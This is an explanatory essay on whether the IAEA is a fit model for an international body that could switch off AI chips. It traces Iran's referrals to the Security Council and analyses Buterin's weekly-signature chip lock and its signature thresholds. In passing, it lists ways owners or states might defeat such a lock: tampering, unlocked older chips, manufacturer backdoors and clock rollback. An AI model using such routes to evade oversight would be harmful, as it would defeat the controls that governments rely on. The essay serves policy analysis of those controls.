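# Verification without enforcement: why the IAEA may be a poor precedent for an AI chip kill switch

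## An inspector that reports and a key-holder that switches chips off

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would monitor the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear material. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report states that break their commitments to the United Nations Security Council, which decides whether to act. A smaller set of proposals would go further by building a lock into the computer chips that advanced AI needs and giving the keys to a chosen body. That body could then stop an AI project immediately, without any government having to carry out its decision. The IAEA's history is a fair guide to a body that inspects AI projects, but it may be a poor guide to one that holds the keys, because the IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a nuclear project.

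### Checking, punishing and preventing

Verification means checking whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement means penalizing violations or making them physically impossible. On a road, a speed camera checks drivers' speed, a fine penalizes speeding, and a limiter on a lorry's engine makes speeding impossible. Most arms-control agreements include verification, of varying quality, but depend on somebody else to penalize violations, and very few make violations physically impossible.

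Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and limit its military use. Its verification work, called safeguards, consists of accounting for, monitoring and inspecting nuclear material under agreements with states, most of which have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. A Director General runs the permanent staff, known as the secretariat, and a Board of Governors made up of 35 states makes the main political decisions. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

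The Security Council is the UN organ that can order sanctions, such as trade restrictions and asset freezes, or authorise military force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of them can veto a resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Companies train these models on computers that process an enormous quantity of text and other data, gradually adjusting the billions of numbers inside each model until its outputs improve. Each step is simple arithmetic, but ordinary processors would take far too long to do it all. Companies therefore use specialised AI chips, which do many multiplications at once, and link tens of thousands or more of them in data centres. They also need chips to run the finished models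 for users.

That dependence makes chips the natural place to check on AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reports that the computing power used for training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Data centres on that scale are hard to hide. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the cooperation of only a few firms. Chips are also what the board calls excludable. A government can keep a chip from a buyer and a manufacturer can design it to stop working, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm and no authority can recall the copies.

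Wasil notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that some advocates want inspectors to track chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. The parallel holds for counting and tracing, but the IAEA cannot switch uranium off, as the key-holder of a kill switch could do with chips.

### From an inspection to a penalty

A nuclear case passes through five sets of hands before anybody pays for a violation.

1. **Inspectors detect.** They visit sites, measure material and compare the results with the state's own declarations. The state can block them by refusing entry or by hiding a site. An opposition group, and not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.
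2. **The secretariat assesses.** Staff decide whether a discrepancy is an error or a sign of something worse, and the Director General reports to the Board. An uncooperative state can draw this out with partial answers.
3. **The Board votes.** A majority can find the state in non-compliance and send the case to New York, the step known as a report to the Security Council. No state has a veto on the Board, but governors vote as their capitals instruct them, and capitals may prefer another round of talks.
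4. **The Council decides.** Any of the five permanent members can stop the case here, on its own, for a friend or for itself.
5. **States act.** Each government has to put sanctions into its own law and make its own banks and customs officers apply them. Some will do it badly.

Inaction at any of these points favours the accused, because the programme continues if the Board postpones a decision or the Council splits. This is a serious weakness when the violation is real, but it also protects a state accused mistakenly or maliciously, since officials and governments in several places must agree before that state suffers any harm.

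The IAEA is fairly typical in this. Wasil and colleagues compared it with four other arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

| Agreement | How the parties check | What can follow a violation | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Agency staff inspect | The Board reports the state to the Security Council | Iran: the Council imposed sanctions |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Each side inspects the other and watches by satellite | A joint commission discusses it and decides by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
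| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors make routine visits, and "challenge" visits at 12 hours' notice | Member states suspend the violator's rights or turn to the Security Council | Syria: members suspended its rights in 2021 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Members exchange information | No formal penalty; all decisions need consensus | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists |
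| Biological Weapons Convention | States report on themselves | States consult one another | A Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff stayed secret until defectors revealed it |

In the Syrian case, the fourth step failed in a body whose founders modelled it on the IAEA. Inspectors did their work, and the members of the chemical weapons organisation imposed the penalty available to them. Only the Security Council could impose binding sanctions, and Russia had already used its veto there to protect Syria. The Soviet case differs because verification failed, which left nobody in a position to make an accusation.

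Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates can only report violations to the Council, which is slightly too strong. Suspending Syria was a penalty, and the IAEA's Statute allows it to cut off assistance and suspend a violator's membership rights. Still, none of the five arrangements includes a power to halt the forbidden activity itself. Wasil and colleagues leave open which actions an AI institution should be able to take alone, and proposals for locked chips are one answer.

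### From a key to a stopped chip

A key-holder is a body that can switch chips off, either by withholding a cryptographic signature they need to keep running or by sending a command that disables them. The signature is a number that the key-holder computes from a message and a secret key. A chip that stores the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

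The two halves of that definition describe quite different mechanisms. Suppose first that chips need a signature to keep running. Each signature lets them run for a fixed period, which is a week in the proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. If the key-holder doesn't sign again before the period ends, the chips stop, whether or not anyone intended it. A strike, a lost key or a quarrel among the key-holders would therefore have the same effect as a deliberate decision to shut the chips down.

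A command-based switch lets chips run until they receive a valid order to stop, so they keep running if no one acts, as in the nuclear case. An owner who expects the order can try to block it by disconnecting the chips from the network. The designer can counter this by making chips stop when they lose contact for too long, but then they again depend on regular permission, and the risk of accidental shutdown returns.

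No government is likely to trust a single holder, so designers divide the key. Under a k-of-n signature threshold, k of the n key-holders must sign before chips may run, so n − k + 1 refusals stop them. With nine holders, that means five refusals if the threshold is five, but only two if it is eight. A high threshold therefore makes dangerous work easy to stop, but it also gives a small minority hold-up power, the ability to extract concessions by threatening to withhold something others need. If the holders must instead approve a stop command, a high threshold makes chips harder to stop. Any n − k + 1 holders can then protect a violator by refusing, and if all must approve, each has in effect the veto that Russia used to protect Syria.

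Owners, manufacturers and governments could also block a key-holder. An owner might tamper with the lock or use older chips without one. A manufacturer might leave a secret way round it. A government might order holders on its territory to sign, or seize their keys. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote that rival states would need hardware able to detect and respond to tampering, and joint audits to assure them there were no backdoors. In mid-2025, estimates of what hardware for verification between states would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. The board wrote mostly about chips that attest to what they are doing, but added that future designs might also enforce a rule.

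A key-holder would still need inspectors. If every chip accepts the same signature, the key-holder can only shut down all the chips fitted with the mechanism at once. Shutting down particular chips, sites, firms or states requires somebody to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Finding that out is verification, and it brings the same problems with access and hidden sites that the IAEA has. The key replaces only the last steps of the nuclear process, in which the Security Council votes and states apply the sanctions.

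### What advocates of an "IAEA for AI" wanted to borrow

The idea drew wide attention in 2023, and its best-known early version was one of the more ambitious. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It would also restrict how widely developers could deploy a system. The IAEA has no such general power over reactors, and the three leaders did not explain how the authority would enforce the restrictions against a government that ignored them.

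António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, took up the comparison within weeks. SBS reported that on 12 June he told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. He made the comparison again on 18 July, in what he called the Security Council's first debate on AI (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He also named as models the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, neither of which is known for coercion. He said the new body should help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

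Later proposals have mostly kept to that range. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places the agency among four institutions and describes a regime in which developers report training runs larger than any before them (about 10²⁶ operations at the time) and independent evaluators test the results. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again suggested an IAEA-like body, this time to coordinate regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and, when AI passed agreed thresholds, convene states, which is roughly the limit of the IAEA's own role in a crisis.

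One could borrow even less from the IAEA and take only its technical methods. Its analysts cross-check states' declarations, the findings of the agency's inspections and other safeguards activities, and information from other sources. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses, without arguing for or against a new agency. Krawec asked how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needed several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could exist.

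The agency's database of public information was the easiest tool to copy. Software updates it twice a day with news, scientific papers and social media posts for analysts to sort, and independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting scored in the middle. AI companies already publish accounts of their models' abilities and risks, and could add more, but only as long as they chose to. A complete list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre, the equivalent of the nuclear inventory, scored low because, Krawec argues, it requires a central body that can compel companies to hand the list over. So even gathering information can require the power to compel, and the inventory, which scored lowest, is the tool a targeted shutdown would need most.

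### Capture, legitimacy and willingness to join

One of three tests for any body of this kind, whether it sends inspectors or holds keys, is how exposed it is to capture, meaning control or steering by a state, firm or faction for its own ends. Inspectors are already exposed. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) warns that a country with its own frontier AI companies might, as a verifier, go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. But a captured inspectorate produces a false report or a stolen secret, and other governments can dispute a report before they act on it. Whoever captured a key-holder could shut down a competitor's data centres, or threaten to, which makes a key-holder a more valuable target. Whether it is also more likely to be captured depends on how many people guard the keys and how closely others watch them.

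Legitimacy can mean the right to decide for others or the belief of those affected that a body has that right, and a body can have one without the other. An inspector needs the right to enter and to report, which the inspected state has usually granted by agreement. A key-holder would also need the right to interrupt the work of people who may never have heard of the key-holder, some of them in countries that had no say in its creation. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted strong public oversight of decisions about the most powerful systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

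The last test is whether states would join at all. Governments accepted IAEA inspectors partly because membership brought help with civilian nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for an AI agreement. Accepting locked chips is a heavier commitment, because a state could no longer break the agreement first and dispute the consequences at the UN afterwards. Some of the states that matter most have held back from much less. The body that 21 countries had in mind in their September 2026 statement would have had no power to switch off chips. Even so, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all missing from the statement. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that a day after the statement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,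 told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure.

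## Iran and the IAEA: from detection to the Security Council

The IAEA's Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice, in February 2006 and September 2026, and the agency had the same legal powers both times. The Council imposed sanctions before the end of 2006, but after the second report it had only held a meeting by late November.

### What the Statute allows

Article XII.A of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, lets it examine the design of nuclear plants, demand operating records and send inspectors (reprinted in full in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The inspectors are to have "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material, and they can question anyone whose job involves that material. The state may send officials with them, provided the officials don't slow them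 down.

These powers are narrower than they sound. Article XII covers only projects that the agency supports and arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards, so what inspectors can do in a country depends on that country's own agreement. Iran's agreement dates from 1974 and covers all its nuclear material. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that such an agreement obliges the agency to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. But routine inspections go to places the state has declared. An optional Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access, but Iran applied one only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

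Under Article XII.C, when the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and report the case to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article sets no deadline. Article 19 of Iran's own agreement adds a lower bar. The Board may also report if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, even without proof that anyone is building a bomb. By 2022 the Board had found non-compliance in only six cases.

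The Board can cut off nuclear aid only if the state hasn't corrected the problem "within a reasonable time". It can then also ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, where every member state has a seat, can suspend a member only for persistent violations, on the Board's recommendation and with two-thirds of the votes cast.

Those penalties made more sense in the 1950s. The drafters expected the agency to store and distribute nuclear fuel, and they even let it require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it. A government that depended on the agency for fuel would have had much to lose. But states mostly bought fuel from one another. Iran got its centrifuge technology from a smuggling network and then built the machines itself, so the Board had little to take back. It did cut technical aid to Iran in March 2007, after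 the Security Council had restricted such aid.

The Board needs two-thirds of the votes cast for budget decisions and a simple majority for almost everything else. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution can pass with the support of less than half the Board, although two-thirds of the members must take part for the meeting to be valid. Russia and China opposed Iran resolutions in June 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, and lost all three votes.

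### From exposure to sanctions, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002, the opposition group disclosed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, both still under construction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while bombs need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. By November they had established that Iran had been developing centrifuges in secret for 18 years.

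The Board could have found non-compliance then, but it only deplored Iran's past breaches. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and they feared that a report to the Security Council would wreck the talks. The arrangement collapsed in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, but it put off the report. Twelve members, including Russia and China, abstained. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour.

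The Council issued a statement in March 2006, demanded in July that Iran stop enriching, and unanimously imposed the first sanctions on 23 December, in resolution 1737. It imposed three more rounds by June 2010. Iran kept enriching throughout, going from a few hundred centrifuges at the end of 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

### The 2015 deal and the snapback clause

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to cap enrichment at 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept closer inspection. In return the Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The resolution also let the Director General report a serious concern about the deal to the Board and the Council at the same time, so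 it could reach the Council sooner.

Western governments worried that Iran might cheat later and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. The snapback clause solved this by letting any party to the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning. The clause would expire on 18 October 2025.

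Snapback is the closest parallel in the Iran case to a chip that stops unless key-holders keep signing. Under snapback, inaction brought the penalty, whereas elsewhere in the nuclear process it protects the accused. One government could also start the process alone, so it mattered a great deal who counted as a party. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. When Washington tried to trigger snapback in 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members refused to recognise the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal.

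### The June 2025 finding and the attack a day later

Starting in 2019, IAEA inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, concluded that three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it to a location the agency does not know.

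On 12 June 2025 the Board acted on those conclusions. MyJoyOnline reported 19 votes in favour, 3 against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites since 2019 was non-compliance under Article XII.C. It separately found that the agency could not rule out diversion of material to weapons, which met the lower standard in Article 19. But the Board left the "timing and content" of its report to the Council for later and endorsed the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran. Iran rejected the finding as political the same day and announced a new enrichment plant, according to Iran International.

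Israel attacked Iran the next morning, so Iran had less than a day of peace in which to reconsider, however much time the Board had meant to give it. The United States joined the attacks, and the IAEA (2025) dated those on nuclear sites to 13–24 June.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The 2025 resolution uses the word "finds", while the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the Board adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, "recalls" the finding and regrets that Iran has failed to remedy its non-compliance "over the past 12 months". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) incorrectly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites. The date matters because Iran blames the attacks for its lack of cooperation, and the attacks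 cannot explain a finding that came before them.

The attacks help explain why Iran then suspended cooperation. It later allowed inspectors to visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones. The agency lost track of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which by its estimate was 440.9 kg just before the attacks. Uranium at that level is a short technical step from weapons grade, and Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors would normally check such material about once a month.

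### Snapback in use

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in late August 2025, about seven weeks before the clause would have expired. They relied on Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal and did not need the Board's finding. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by 9 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) gives the time as midnight GMT, which is why some accounts date the return to 28 September.

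The sanctions included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and limits on ballistic missiles. Formally, the clause had worked as intended.

Russia and China deny that snapback took effect. They argue that the three European governments never validly activated it, so resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the subject left the Council's agenda. France replies, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), that the old resolutions regained legal force on 27 September and that the Secretary-General acknowledged this. A United Nations press release records that the UN Secretariat acted on France's view by reinstating the sanctions list and the web page of the committee that oversees it. Most Council members seem to agree with France, or at least to be willing to discuss the matter. In March 2026 Russia and China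 tried to block a discussion of the committee. The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it, and Dawn reported that Russia and China lost 11–2.

Winning the legal argument over snapback has not restored effective UN enforcement. The National (2026) described the sanctions committee in September 2026 as largely paralysed, with no chair and no panel of experts to investigate violations. Snapback could restore a legal duty without anyone's vote, but it could not make two permanent members carry out that duty or staff the bodies meant to oversee it. A chip lock would differ because it would stop the chip whether or not Moscow accepted the legal reasoning.

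### The 2026 report and the veto

Meanwhile the Board kept postponing its own report. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western governments behind the resolutions, lists postponements in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. In November the Board did pass a resolution demanding information about the stockpile. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. Over the summer Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

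On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 members in favour, 3 (China, Russia and Niger) against and 8 abstaining. The 35th member could not vote because it had fallen behind on its dues. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board asked Grossi to send the Council the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report, and to keep sending it his quarterly reports on Iran. The Board again backed a diplomatic settlement, and its referral did not itself impose a penalty.

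Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of the sanctions experts for a year. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The sanctions themselves stayed in force. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel had no members at the time, because those António Guterres had proposed never won approval. The veto ended the prospect of an official UN account of who was breaking the sanctions. The American delegate argued that Russia and China intended this, because the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. Russia's ambassador replied that the sanctions were illegal, so the panel had no legal basis either.

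Western governments might set up their own monitoring team. Several did so for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China would find it easier to dismiss than a UN panel.

The Council took up the Board's report on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access and reminded it of its legal obligation. *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reported that Russia rejected the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the Board's move as largely symbolic, given that Russia and China could veto a Council resolution.

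By mid-November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Grossi suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

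### How long it took

| Stage | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure or detection to finding of non-compliance | August 2002 to September 2005: 3 years 1 month | Early 2019 to June 2025: over 6 years |
| Finding to the Board's vote to report | 133 days | 454 days |
| Vote to new Security Council sanctions | 322 days | None by late November 2026 |
| Whole process | 4 years 4 months | Over 7 years and unfinished |

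The second column leaves out the two consequences Iran suffered, because neither came through the Board. Israel attacked one day after the finding. Snapback restored the old sanctions 107 days after the finding, under the separate authority of the 2015 deal.

In both cases, most of the time passed before there was any finding, which weakens the hope that a key-holder would be much faster than the IAEA. The steps that a key would replace took less than a year in the first case, and a key would not have helped anyone learn what had happened at Turquzabad. Some of the early delay was also deliberate, because governments in 2003 knew a finding would lead to the Security Council and wanted to bargain first. If a finding had led straight to a shutdown, they would have had more reason to hold back, and Iran would have had more reason to hide things from the inspectors.

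### Iran's complaint and the Western reply

Iran says Western governments have turned a technical agency into a political weapon. In June 2025 it pointed out that none of the agency's reports had referred to non-compliance. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the Statute leaves the formal finding to the Board, and Grossi's report supplied the evidence for it. Iran's complaint about 2026 is stronger. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its foreign ministry protested that the Board had demanded compliance without mentioning the strikes. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that in November Najafi called this a reversal of cause and effect. One of the four governments that proposed the September resolution had bombed the sites in question. Russia and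 China joined Iran in stating that the report had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

The Western governments replied that the questions about undeclared sites had been unresolved for more than six years before the finding, that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, and that the Board had to make the report.

Iran has the weaker case on the uranium traces, because it had years of peace in which to explain them and did not. Its safety concerns about access are legitimate for bombed buildings, but they do not apply to the undamaged plants it also closed to inspectors in the summer of 2026. It has also refused to provide updated accounts of its nuclear material, which it could do without letting inspectors into the bombed sites.

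The Board chose to wait for 15 months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had no choice. It made a political decision to use a compulsory report as a bargaining chip, although for most of that period the decision worked in Iran's favour. Arguments about whether particular states steer the agency itself began long before this dispute.

### Whose failure?

Verification in Iran has broken down, but hardly because the inspectors were negligent. Critics who say the IAEA failed can point out that outsiders exposed Natanz and that the agency cannot now account for material that might make ten bombs. But in the 1990s its inspectors had little authority to look beyond what Iran declared, and in 2019 their own sampling found traces of uranium at a site Iran had tried to clean. They lost track of the stockpile because Israel and the United States bombed the sites that held it and Iran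 would not let inspectors in afterwards.

The IAEA's inspectors did their job but its Board did not, so the agency's defenders are wrong to blame only the Security Council. The four Western governments acknowledged this in September 2026, when they said that Grossi's team had done its job and it was time for the Board to do the same. Those governments shared responsibility for the delay, since they had submitted the June 2025 resolution that first put off reporting Iran to the Council.

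The vetoes explain why the Council has taken no new action since September. It is less clear what a united Council could have added, with the old sanctions already back in force and Iran at war. The earlier case is a better test of what Council action can achieve, because the Council acted four times in under four years, with Russian and Chinese votes. Sanctions may well have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but Iran kept adding centrifuges until it agreed to remove most of them.

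## Buterin's proposal: chips that stop without weekly signatures

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) outlined a lock for AI that would stop the chips in large data centres unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The lock would act directly on the machines, unlike sanctions, which punish a government. Iran kept its centrifuges running through four rounds of UN sanctions because the sanctions did nothing to the machines. Buterin's outline is only a few paragraphs long and leaves open most of the engineering and nearly all of the politics.

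### A fallback in case liability is too weak

Buterin is an unlikely advocate of a global off switch. The essay's title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", his programme for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. He turned to regulation because people who work on AI safety objected that AI might match human abilities within three years and far exceed them three years after that, leaving too little time to build the defences he wanted. So he asked what rules he would support if the danger was high and only about five years away.

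Buterin began with legal liability. People harmed by an AI system could sue its users, the companies that offer it as a service, or its developers. He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. Liability rules don't require lawmakers to guess how future AI will work. But lawsuits do little to restrain armed forces, and Buterin thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster involving superintelligent AI. He would choose the chip lock if he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

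Buterin's proposal is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He wrote that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The case for the pause depends heavily on this guess about human motivation.

Buterin chose to limit hardware after watching SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model, V3, for about $6 million. He concluded that rules based on current methods go out of date quickly, whereas the amount of computing power has mattered through several generations of AI. But cheaper methods would also weaken a pause. DeepSeek spent about a seventeenth of the California threshold, and a saving of that size would more than offset a tenfold cut in computing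 power. It would offset much less of a hundredfold cut, so the pause's effect depends heavily on which end of Buterin's range it reaches.

Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. Aiming for less than 100% avoids what he called a dystopian effort to put spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or to force harsh measures on small countries. He also expected the nuisance of going online once a week to discourage governments from extending the lock to consumer devices later. That last argument isn't convincing, because most phones and laptops already go online every day, so their owners would hardly notice one more check.

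### What happens each week

Suppose the chips need permission for the week beginning 4 January. Each of the three bodies uses its secret key to sign a short message containing that date. Buterin does not specify the message, but it must include a date or a counter, because otherwise an owner could save one set of signatures and reuse it forever. The message contains nothing about any particular chip, owner or country.

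The bodies then publish their signatures, and data centres copy them onto their machines. One set works for every chip in the world. However, the three bodies could sign and then pass the signatures privately to a favoured army while everyone else's chips stopped. As an optional remedy, Buterin suggests that each chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers store. The favoured army could not then keep the signatures to itself. Buterin would use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Blockchain developers already use versions short enough for a small device to check.

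Each machine contains a trusted hardware chip, a small component built to resist tampering, that checks the signatures and the date. If all three signatures are valid, it lets the main processor run until the week ends. The chip needs its own reliable clock, because an owner who could turn the clock back could keep using January's signatures in June.

If the next set of signatures does not arrive in time, the processor stops. Buterin calls this a soft pause, and nothing in his outline destroys the hardware, so a later set would presumably restart it. But because all three signatures are required, losing one key would stop every chip permanently unless someone could replace the key, and Buterin describes no procedure for that. Such a procedure would need its own safeguards, because whoever could replace the keys would control the chips.

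The lock also works only on hardware built with it. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, the older, unlocked chips would still provide 10% of the total after a little more than three years and 1% after nearly seven. A scheme that began in early 2027 would therefore reach Buterin's lower target in 2030 and his upper one in 2033, or somewhat sooner if owners scrapped their old chips. It would be of little use in an emergency before then.

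### One refusal stops the chips

A Security Council veto, like those Russia and China cast over Iran in September 2026, blocks action. Under Buterin's rule, all three bodies must sign each week for the chips to keep running, so one refusal stops them. A reckless AI project backed by one permanent member would be safe from Council action, but under Buterin's rule its backers would have to persuade all three bodies.

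If a body abstains from signing, every chip stops, whereas a UN Security Council resolution can still pass when a permanent member abstains.

Buterin requires that at least one of the three bodies have no military affiliation. This condition matters only because all three must sign, which lets the civilian body stop the chips by withholding its signature. If two signatures were enough, two bodies with military ties could keep the chips running over its objections. Giving the civilian body this veto fits Buterin's view that militaries are the main danger.

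Buterin calls the bodies major and international, but he does not name them or explain how they would reach a decision. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reported in September that experts were still considering who would decide when to use an emergency stop.

Few boards made up of governments would want to debate AI chips 52 times a year, so a board would more likely tell its staff to sign every week unless it voted to stop. That could undo the reversal, because a divided board would leave the chips running. A majority that preferred to wait could also postpone the vote from meeting to meeting, as the IAEA's Board did for 15 months over Iran. The bodies could avoid this by requiring a fresh vote before every signature, but then a board that failed to agree would shut down the world's data centres without having decided to. Buterin's scheme needs a rule between these two,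 and it is hard to see what that rule would be.

### How many signatures to require

A key-holder can make the mistake of refusing to sign when nothing is wrong, or of continuing to sign in a real emergency. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 2% chance per year of wrongly refusing and a 20% chance of wrongly signing in an emergency, and that their mistakes are independent. These numbers are invented to show how the signature threshold works.

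If all three bodies must sign, one wrongful refusal is enough to stop the chips, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. In an emergency, the chips keep running only if all three wrongly sign, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two signatures are enough, a wrongful stop takes at least two wrongful refusals, and its probability falls to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. But the probability that the chips keep running in an emergency rises to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, because only two bodies have to wrongly sign.

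| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Wrongful stop, per year | Failure to stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.0008% | 48.8% |

Buterin's three-out-of-three rule is therefore the best of these rules in an emergency and the worst the rest of the time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one wrongful stop under it is about 45%. Even that assumes very dependable bodies, because a 2% yearly failure rate allows each of them to miss only about one signature in 2,600.

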